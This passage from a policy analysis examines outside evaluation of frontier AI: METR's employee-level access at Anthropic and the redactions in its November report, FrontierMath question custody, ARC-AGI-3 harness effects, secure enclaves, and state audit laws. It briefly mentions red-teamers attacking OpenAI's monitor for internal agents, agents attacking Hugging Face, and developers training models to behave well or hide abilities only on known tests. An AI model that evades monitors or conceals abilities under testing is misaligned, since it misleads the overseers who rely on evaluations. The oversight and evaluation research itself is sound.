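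The developer still decides what is confidential, and a contract seen by Reuters can bar an evaluator from publishing any confidential information in a report without the company's consent. Facts that help to judge a model's risk are often ones a competitor would like to know, such as how efficiently the developer trains its models or which safeguard it has not finished. Developers can also edit more than confidential details. OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to РБК-Україна, though the researchers said that the main conclusions stayed the same.

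The fear of leaks is reasonable, given that hackers probed METR's systems this year. To guard against leaks, METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, including which developer made it, and they refer to it by a codename. This should make leaks between competitors less likely, but it also means that few people at METR can compare developers.

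On October 14 METR published its own proposals, *Our approach to working with AI companies*. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and to let evaluators publish assessments promptly and disclose redactions and limits on their access. Private interviews are hard to combine with the idea of having employees watch the evaluators.

### Anthropic's three levels of access

By October 8 Anthropic had become more flexible in talks with some evaluators, and on October 15 it announced an agreement with METR. CNA, which carried the Reuters report, says Anthropic is developing three levels of access.

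| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | What the evaluator needs for an investigation with a narrow scope | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information than at the first level | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

METR is the only evaluator at the third level so far. Six of its employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly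 defined categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction, provided it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

CNA reports that METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, whereas UA.News, relaying a TechCrunch report, says METR may have to leave these out of its publications. The difference is important because an evaluator can take into account what it has seen, even if it cannot describe it. If METR never sees how Anthropic designs its models, it may miss a risk without knowing it.

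SecureBio is at the first level. It has published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and greater publication rights after this review. That may be a sensible way to build trust with a new evaluator, but it also gives an evaluator that wants more access and rights a reason to avoid displeasing the company that grants them.

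Faculty was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic announced, but in October the partnership was still at an early stage. Faculty, which Anthropic pays, had less access and weaker publication rights than METR, which it does not pay. This could be because Anthropic has worked with METR for years and with Faculty only briefly in this role. A reader told only that Anthropic has "embedded evaluators" would not know which of the two arrangements applied to a given report.

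OpenAI has also let in outside evaluators. An employee of METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents for misbehaviour, and they found several new weaknesses. METR published the work on October 22, having done similar work at Anthropic in March.

### METR's November report on Anthropic

On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. From August 12 to October 29, METR had studied whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any change came from using AI to develop AI. If that effect is strong, dangerous capabilities could arrive sooner than anyone has prepared for.

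According to METR's list, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, figures on training efficiency and computing power, staff surveys, and internal documents about research done by AI. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, within an agreed scope that left out particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive to share.

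METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but considers that number very uncertain.

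In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and one person's productivity is not the same as a company's progress. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would make the acceleration look larger than it is. However, further automation of research could speed up progress more than the index suggests.

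#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He said that METR had complete independence in forming its conclusions,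 and that he agreed with many of them.

McCandlish's two reasons deserve different weight, because keeping a recipe for faster AI from reckless developers would benefit everyone, while commercial secrecy mainly benefits Anthropic and its shareholders. Readers cannot tell which reason explains a given gap in the report. Someone with access to the full text and no stake in Anthropic could, but the agreement did not assign anyone to check.

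Outsiders can check part of the result. Anthropic's published technical document for Haiku 5.5 had already reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. As thezvi points out, someone who looks only at released models can still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. METR's access to unreleased models therefore made a real difference to the result, but others cannot repeat the calculation without the same access.

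#### Whether the findings show independence

METR's main conclusion, that Anthropic's products were improving twice as fast as before, is weak evidence of METR's independence from the company. The conclusion was embarrassing for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown. But it may also have appealed to investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

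METR's companion report is more persuasive. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". It is hard to see how Anthropic gains from that conclusion. METR (2026) had already found in May that the corresponding part of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about overall risk. To the credit of both, Anthropic gave METR more access after that review.

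The November report should not count as a test of the terms announced in October. McCandlish said the work began well before Anthropic's plans for embedded evaluators and is separate from them. Under the older terms, Anthropic could remove anything non-public, while the new ones allow redactions only in defined categories. The three known categories would not obviously cover figures on training efficiency or internal test scores, so under the new terms Anthropic might have had to leave much more of the report unredacted, or it might have shared less with METR.

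### Whether METR is independent enough

If readers have to take METR's word for its conclusions, they need to know whom METR depends on. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

Under its rules, METR also cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Most of its money comes from donations by foundations and individuals, and a small amount comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Anthropic therefore cannot punish METR by cutting its budget, as it could with a paid evaluator.

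This answers only part of the criticism, since Sacks was also talking about investors and personal ties. An outside investor in Anthropic is not an employee, and a rule about donations does not cover friendships or former colleagues. METR says it discloses in its assessments any conflicts of interest it cannot remove, but readers who already distrust METR would have to trust it to recognise those conflicts.

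METR also depends on developers for things other than money. They give it free use of their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations, and it needs their permission to study unreleased models. METR helped develop the idea of matching a developer's safeguards to measured capabilities. Many developers have since adopted policies based on this idea, and METR has advised some of them on these policies. This makes METR well qualified to judge such policies, but less likely to notice if the basic idea is wrong. A second evaluator with a different background would help more with that problem than stricter rules on donations would.

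Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. Anthropic is already working with METR, SecureBio and Faculty and is in talks with others, including Hugging Face, which Nvidia is buying. But Anthropic chooses all of these evaluators and decides how much each one sees. Adding more evaluators does not reduce the control of the few developers that admit them. A hostile developer could even exploit a long list by giving the most access to whichever evaluator had been least troublesome.

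### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators place examiners permanently inside the largest banks. In both cases, outsiders work alongside staff for long periods, see internal records, and can notice a bad practice before it causes harm. The comparison is much weaker on who has power over whom. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks.

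| | OCC examiners at a large national bank | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The OCC | Anthropic |
| Who pays for them | The OCC, mainly from compulsory fees on banks | METR's donors |
| Why they can be there | The law requires the bank to admit them | Anthropic agreed to admit them |
| What they can demand | The bank's records, and answers from its officers under oath | What the agreement allows |
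| What they publish | Very little; examination reports are confidential | Assessments, with redactions |
| What they can do about a problem | The OCC can order changes, impose fines and remove managers | Report it |

A bank cannot replace the OCC's examiners with another regulator's because it disliked last year's report. Anthropic could presumably end its arrangement with METR, although doing so would attract attention. The OCC also shows that companies can pay for their own examinations without controlling the examiners, since banks pay its fees but cannot negotiate them or withhold them after a harsh finding.

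Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security consultancy, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and contrasted them with the teams of rotating examiners at large banks. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents that an employee receives. Krell still prefers the arrangement to having none. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more enthusiastic and hoped it would become standard among developers.

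Rotation is also useful because examiners who share an office with the people they examine may slowly come to see problems as those people do, even if nobody pressures them. METR's six employees will face the same risk if they stay for years.

METR can publish its findings, which is one advantage it has over bank examiners. But the OCC doesn't need to publish its confidential reports, because it can make a bank fix a problem without telling the public. METR can only tell people what it found and hope that Anthropic, or someone with power over Anthropic, acts on it, so redactions take away part of its only influence. Congress could partly make up for this. thezvi endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and argues that legislators should read METR's full report. That would show the evidence to people who can compel a developer to act, without publishing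 a guide to faster AI for its competitors.

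## FrontierMath and secure hardware: who keeps the test questions

Access like METR's at Anthropic requires a developer to trust an evaluator with its secrets, and if the test questions are secret, the evaluator must also trust the developer. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the evaluator has to send its questions there in readable form, and the developer could then train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. The developer could instead give the evaluator the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but then it risks losing a very expensive product.

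*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a model that has already seen the test questions to a student who peeked at the exam paper. Such leaks seem to be common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in the training of about half of 31 models. Other research it cites found that leaked questions raised scores more when there were more of them and when the model was larger. Developers often promise by contract not to log an evaluator's questions, but the evaluator has to trust them. An evaluator could keep its test secret if it received an unprotected copy of the model, but developers are even less willing to take that risk than evaluators are to share their questions. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model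 this way.

Either one side has to trust the other, or both have to trust a third party or a machine that neither can inspect. With the mathematics test FrontierMath, the evaluator trusted the developer, which also owned the questions.

### OpenAI's ownership of FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath, a math test for AI models, in November 2024. Professional mathematicians wrote the problems. A typical one takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, but a computer can check the answer in seconds. In December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25%, far above earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the test.

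Epoch had not yet explained what OpenAI received for its money. The terms became public in January 2025, after a contractor for Epoch complained in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that the mathematicians had not been properly told about the funding. TechCrunch reported in *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) that six contributors had not known OpenAI would have exclusive access to their work.

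Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them all. OpenAI could see all the questions and solutions except 50 solutions that Epoch was holding back. Epoch may test any company's model on the problems and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions to anyone else. A competitor could therefore learn its model's score but could not study the problems as OpenAI could.

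Epoch's accounts of what it was free to say don't quite match. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that the contract had kept it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder. In a later clarification, Epoch agreed that it had needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, but said it had been free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work. The contract therefore doesn't explain why so many contributors didn't know this.

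There was a similar problem with the questions Epoch held back. Besiroglu described them as an existing safeguard, but according to the clarification, Epoch was still "finalizing" the set. If so, the set could not have been used to check o3's score when OpenAI announced it.

OpenAI also promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Even if OpenAI kept this promise, it could have used the problems in other ways, such as choosing between two versions of a model or finding out which kinds of mathematics needed more training data. There is no evidence that it did, but a competitor deciding whether to accept FrontierMath scores would want to know whether it had, and Epoch could not have told them.

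#### What the held-back problems show

Epoch later added a harder set, called Tier 4, and held back both the questions and the solutions for part of it. This protects the test better than withholding only the solutions, because a company with the questions could hire mathematicians to solve them. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the exact split and compares how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored on each part.

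| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 290 | 48 |
| Questions OpenAI could see | 290 | 28 |
| Solutions OpenAI could see | 237 | 28 |
| Score where OpenAI had the solutions | 52% | 25% |
| Score on the rest | 42% | 55% |

On Tiers 1–3, the model did better on problems whose solutions OpenAI had, as one would expect if OpenAI had misused them. On Tier 4, it did much better on problems OpenAI had never seen. Epoch considers neither difference statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* had earlier reported a similar pattern on Tier 4, where five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved at least once were among the 20 hidden from OpenAI.

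This makes large-scale cheating unlikely, but it can't rule out a small advantage. With only 53 hidden solutions in Tiers 1–3, luck alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 15 percentage points. The comparison also assumes that the hidden problems are about as hard as the others. Holding back more problems would make the comparison more sensitive, but OpenAI would then be paying for problems it couldn't fully use.

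Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, so they can refuse if they dislike the terms. It also promised to disclose both publicly from the outset. But these changes did not remove OpenAI's access to the existing math problems.

#### FrontierMath in 2026

In June 2026 Epoch released a second version of FrontierMath, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, leaving 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4. OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset. The errors may have lasted longer because the problems were secret, since outsiders can't report mistakes in problems they haven't seen. A developer with access can find mistakes that its competitors don't know about.

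OpenAI claimed in its September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 98% on Tier 4. Two of the 43 problems are public and don't count towards the score, so Astra probably missed one of the remaining 41. The test can hardly distinguish between the best models any more, no matter who holds the answers.

Epoch now also uses problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a set of 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August. A model has to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes another set whose solutions must also be verifiable by computer. This removes most of the custody problem because there is no answer key to steal.

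It does not remove all of it, because part of an answer may already be public. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author hadn't known about and that let it skip much of the work. Safety tests can rarely use the same approach. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon can't publish the question and have a computer check the answer.

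### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A custodian keeps the questions secret and usually also decides how a model may take the test, and that decision can change the score more than a leak would. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, which puts models into unfamiliar games whose rules they have to work out. To play, a model needs software called a harness, which passes it the state of the game, carries out its moves and determines what it remembers.

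ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results published on September 3, 2026. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

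Memory seems to have mattered more than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% on the adapter, 34 points above its best result on the Standard harness. OpenAI had noticed the effect before, reporting in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations tripled its own models' scores.

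The Standard harness is the same for all developers, so it suits comparisons between them. The adapter comes closer to showing what Astra can do when its developer sets it up well, which is what a regulator worried about dangerous abilities would want to know. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. Many reports did this when they set Astra's 99.9%, from the adapter, beside the 7.8% that the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. TNW admits that it did so too.

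ARC Prize handled this well by publishing both numbers and describing both harnesses. OpenAI's announcement used the higher number. If a law allowed the release of any model that scored below, say, 80% on a test of some dangerous ability, a gap like this could decide whether a model passed. The developer would argue for the harness that made its model look weaker. An approved evaluation therefore has to specify the harness as well as the questions, and probably update it as developers find better ones.

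### How a secure enclave keeps both secrets

A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that runs a computation without showing its contents to the machine's owner. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign messages. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. While the enclave runs, the chip encrypts everything it holds in memory with a temporary key, so a technician who examined the memory would find only scrambled data.

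Trask and colleagues describe how to use this for an evaluation. Somewhat simplified, the steps are:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree to work together, and one of them rents a machine with an enclave. The only special power this gives the renter is to switch the enclave off.
2. As the enclave starts, it calculates a fingerprint of each layer of its software. Changing even one character of the software changes the fingerprint. The chip signs the fingerprints, and this signed statement of what is running is called an attestation.
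3. Each side checks the attestation for itself. It can build the same software from public source code and see whether the fingerprints match. The attestation also has to include a random number that the checker has just sent, which stops anyone from reusing an old one.
4. The developer sends the model and the evaluator sends the questions, both through encrypted connections that end inside the enclave. Each side also submits the code it needs to run.
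5. Each side reads the other's code and approves it. The enclave runs nothing without both approvals.
6. The enclave puts the questions to the model, releases the agreed result to the agreed recipients, and shuts down, which destroys the temporary key.

The code review in step 5 is difficult because the evaluator needs to know that the developer's code won't copy the questions into its output, but that code may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues would let a company black out the sensitive parts, provided the enclave confirms that those parts use only operations from an approved list. The list would include harmless operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, but not opening a network connection. The evaluator would then know that the hidden code cannot send the questions anywhere, without learning how the model works.

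The agreed program determines how much information leaves the enclave. A single score reveals very little about the questions or the model. A score for every question reveals more, and some tests need a person to read the answers. The two sides have to settle what the program will release beforehand, because the enclave will run it as agreed even if they carelessly allowed it to reveal too much.

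An enclave might also have helped with Irregular's mistake. The enclave's software has to block or restrict outgoing messages, and both sides check that software before the test starts. But hacking tests are much more complicated than a list of questions, and nobody seems to have run one in an enclave yet.

### From GPT-2 to a Gemini model

OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, tried the method in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the very small trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a public model from 2019, to stand in for its own. The write-up does not specify which version of GPT-2 they used, but even the largest has only 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The institute supplied five rows from a public set of biology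 questions. The enclave used an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud.

Writing and approving the evaluation took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call, and computation took just over one minute of that. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) says that running the evaluation took "under two hours", so the two accounts may be timing different things. Either way, the human steps took much longer than the computation, even though there were no secrets to argue about. All the participants could see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. They also found the security checks hard to follow and wanted an indicator like the padlock in web browsers.

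Two years later, Google supplied a model of its own, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for a pilot announced on August 27, 2026. AVERI, a nonprofit institute that works on AI auditing, tested it on questions from MLCommons, an industry group that produces AI benchmarks. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model with its own secret questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. Google could see neither the questions nor the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, and neither evaluator could see the model's weights.

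AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and judged them by hand, so more than a score left the enclave. This doesn't break the arrangement, since Google's secret was the model itself. The technical paper shows that two organisations were willing to put confidential material into the same enclave, but it gives no scores and doesn't show whether the model was safe.

The pilot also fell short of the full method. AVERI could not inspect all of the code because Google's engineers would have needed too long to rewrite the model's software using only public components. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get exactly the same fingerprint, because Google's build process uses private signing keys. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the setup anyway. Half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, which doesn't make the paper wrong but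 helps explain why it promotes the pilot as a world first.

Model size is another obstacle. Flash Lite ran on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips just to hold its weights. Enclaves on many chips have to exchange data, and Trask and colleagues warned in 2024 that the timing of these exchanges could reveal something about the model even if the data is encrypted. The slowdown from encryption, at under 5%, should be less of a worry.

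### Proving which model answered

An enclave can hide a model so well that the evaluator can't be sure which model it tested. A developer could submit a cautious version for the test and sell customers a different one. To prevent this, the developer could publish a fingerprint of the tested weights, called a commitment. It could later prove to customers that each answer it sells them came from weights with the same fingerprint, without showing them the weights.

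Proofs of this kind rely on mathematics, so they don't need a trusted chip, but they have required a lot of computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's own method takes a few milliseconds. The provider commits to a record of the calculation and reveals only a small part of it for checking, instead of proving the whole calculation. The proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes. It also gives a different kind of guarantee, which depends partly on how well the internal workings of different models can be told apart.

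Besides speed, another difficulty is keeping the weights secret. *Sable* (2026) presents a system that can prove a model's output to the last bit, but each proof reveals a little about the calculation. Someone who collected about 20,000 proofs could work out the weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve, a competing system, hides the weights and produces proofs 6 to 27 times smaller.

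In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) claims to go further and prove individual answers from a commercial service without changing how the service runs or revealing its weights, hidden instructions or hidden reasoning. Song reports that the checks never rejected an honest calculation in more than 3 million trials on parts of five models, so an honest company would rarely face a false accusation. Whether a dishonest company would get caught depends on the mathematical argument, much of which Song has had a computer check. Song works alone, and the paper appeared only in November, so other researchers have had little time to look for mistakes.

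None of these systems keeps the test questions secret, since the company that runs the model still has to read them. They would complement an enclave, which keeps the questions secret, by proving that customers get the model that was tested.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes new hardware that combines several of these functions. The devices could run secret tests regularly during a model's training and show that the tests ran on the right model. Developers who never see the questions would find it much harder to train a model to behave well, or to hide an ability, only on those questions.

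### Who signs the attestation

An enclave replaces trust in the developer or evaluator with trust in the companies behind the machine. Trask and colleagues say this plainly: the cloud provider and the chip maker together could defeat the protection. It would also fail if the secret numbers in a chip leaked, or if the manufacturer mishandled the keys it uses to vouch for its chips. The lowest layers of software in the chip are closed, so users have to rely on the manufacturer for those. In the 2026 pilot, the main companies had these roles:

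| Company | Role | Why the evaluator had to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Owned the model, ran the cloud, signed and verified the attestation | It could approve a false attestation of its own machine |
| Intel | Made the main processor | It vouches for the processor, whose lowest layers are closed |
| Nvidia | Made the chip that ran the model | It vouches for that chip |
| OpenMined | Wrote the software that managed the approvals | A flaw could expose the questions, though outsiders can read the code |

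So Google was being tested and also ran many of the systems meant to protect the evaluator from it. An independent cloud and an independent verifier would fix most of this, and Trask and colleagues plan to revisit it. Replacing Nvidia would be harder. Both pilots used its H100 chips, most large developers buy from it, and it has its own interest in how models score. If secret tests had to run in Nvidia's enclaves, one company would again control the approved way to run them, even if it never wrote a question or graded an answer.

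Trask and colleagues take some comfort that the closed layers are identical for every user, because the operator of one machine can't alter them to spy on a particular victim. This should reassure an American evaluator who is worried about Google, but it is much less reassuring to a foreign government that suspects the manufacturer of building the same weakness into every chip.

China has already voiced this suspicion. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks from "backdoors", or hidden ways into a system, in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market under American export controls. The regulator pointed to calls by American lawmakers for advanced chips to include location tracking, and asked Nvidia to explain the risks and supply documents. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors that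 would allow remote access or control. A few days later, its chief security officer argued that backdoors would be dangerous because hackers could find them too.

Nvidia's denial seems more likely to be true than the regulator's accusation. The regulator published no technical evidence, and it had other reasons to discourage purchases of American chips, since China wants its own chip industry to grow. Nvidia also had a lot to lose, because a proven backdoor would frighten customers everywhere. But Beijing can refuse a result without proving a backdoor, and Nvidia can't easily show that its chips have none. The H20 belongs to the same generation as the H100 used in both pilots. Inspectors could examine the design, much as British inspectors examined Huawei's source code, but they would also have to confirm that the finished chips matched it.

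A Chinese chip would raise the same doubts in Washington. The two countries could run each test on both an American and a Chinese chip, and accept the score only if the results agree. Forging a result would then require both manufacturers to cheat. But the model and the questions would be less safe, because they would have to enter both enclaves, and a backdoor in either chip would be enough to steal them. Using both chips could work for tests whose questions are not very sensitive and for models whose weights are already public. American and Chinese negotiators would find it much harder to agree to this for the models and weapons questions that worry them most.

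## Licensed auditors in California and Illinois

METR, Irregular and Faculty needed a developer's permission to test its internal models, but not a licence. Some American lawmakers want a public body to decide which private evaluators are competent and independent, and let developers choose from those it approves. The Consumer Product Safety Commission already runs a system like this for toys, whose makers can hire any laboratory on its list. Illinois and California each enacted part of such a system for AI in 2026. Illinois requires audits but does not license the auditors. California will license auditors, though hiring one will be optional. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would both require audits and license the auditors.

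### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed this model in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Clark worked at OpenAI then and later co-founded Anthropic. They argued that governments lack the expertise and speed to regulate AI directly, and that self-regulation by companies lacks accountability. Their proposal works roughly like this:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
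2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve those outcomes.
3. AI companies have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and can switch.
4. The government checks how well the private regulators do and can suspend or withdraw their licences.

The private regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, while the government would still set the goal. The nonprofit Fathom has turned the idea into "independent verification organisations", or IVOs. An IVO has less power than Clark and Hadfield's private regulators, because it mostly assesses developers rather than governing them. King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, prefers licensing IVOs to putting detailed technical standards into law, because the best methods will keep changing.

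### Two states and a federal bill

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | Yes, large ones, every year | No | Yes, large ones every year; the very largest also need an IVO |
| Who approves evaluators? | Nobody | The state's Government Operations Agency | A new Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | No dependence on the company's management; no interest likely to impair objectivity | Left mostly to licensing rules |
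| What the evaluator examines | Whether the developer followed the law and its own safety framework | Risks of a model, or controls needed to comply with state law | Compliance, and for the very largest whether catastrophic risk is acceptably low |
| Who pays | The developer | The developer may pay | The developer hires the IVO |
| Legal benefit | No immunity; may help to show compliance | A court may consider the audit in a lawsuit | No immunity in the sponsors' summary |
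| Dates | First audits from January 1, 2028 | Criteria for IVOs by January 1, 2028; registry of auditors by January 1, 2029 | Introduced July 2026 |

#### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois's law passed the state senate by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. The audit applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, they must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

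Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but the developer may forbid copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. A lead auditor signs the report, which must cover any material departures from the law, the developer's internal controls, the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

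The state also gets a redacted copy, according to both Latham & Watkins and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The developer must keep the full version while it deploys the model and for five years afterwards, so the Attorney General could presumably demand it in a lawsuit. But officials deciding whether to sue would at first be missing much the same information as the public.

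The audit examines a developer's conduct more than its models. A developer with a modest safety plan could get a good report by following it, provided the plan covers the topics in the law. The release of a model doesn't depend on the result. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, which is at most 0.6% of a covered developer's annual revenue. The published report may therefore matter more to a developer than the fine.

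Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, point out that the Illinois law creates no licence, registry or disciplinary board for auditors. The law does require "demonstrated competence", including experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, and work that meets generally accepted auditing standards. Accounting firms know how to audit a company against a set of controls but lack the technical experience, while AI evaluators have the opposite problem. The Malackowskis run an AI assurance company and would benefit from a new profession of AI auditors, but their description of the gap seems right.

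The law bans auditors from having financial interests in developers, but it does not rule out evaluators with research ties to them. METR's funding rules would probably satisfy the ban. Faculty is a harder case because its owner, Accenture, has a joint business with Anthropic. The ban may not cover that business, since it is not a shareholding.

The companies that face the audit helped shape it. Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the law. The X Radio, a local news outlet, reports that concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others led to amendments on auditors' qualifications, the audit's contents and the protection of confidential information. These amendments may well have made the law more workable, and clearer qualifications should help keep out incompetent auditors.

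#### California licenses the auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on September 9, 2026. SB 813 creates the IVOs. By January 1, 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish application requirements, selection criteria, and procedures for suspending or removing IVOs. The grounds it must consider include false statements, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an IVO take payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", provided the payment doesn't depend on the findings.

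Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so California will be approving the evaluators more than the tests they run. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Their advice could help the agency write criteria that several companies accept, although those companies will later hire the IVOs.

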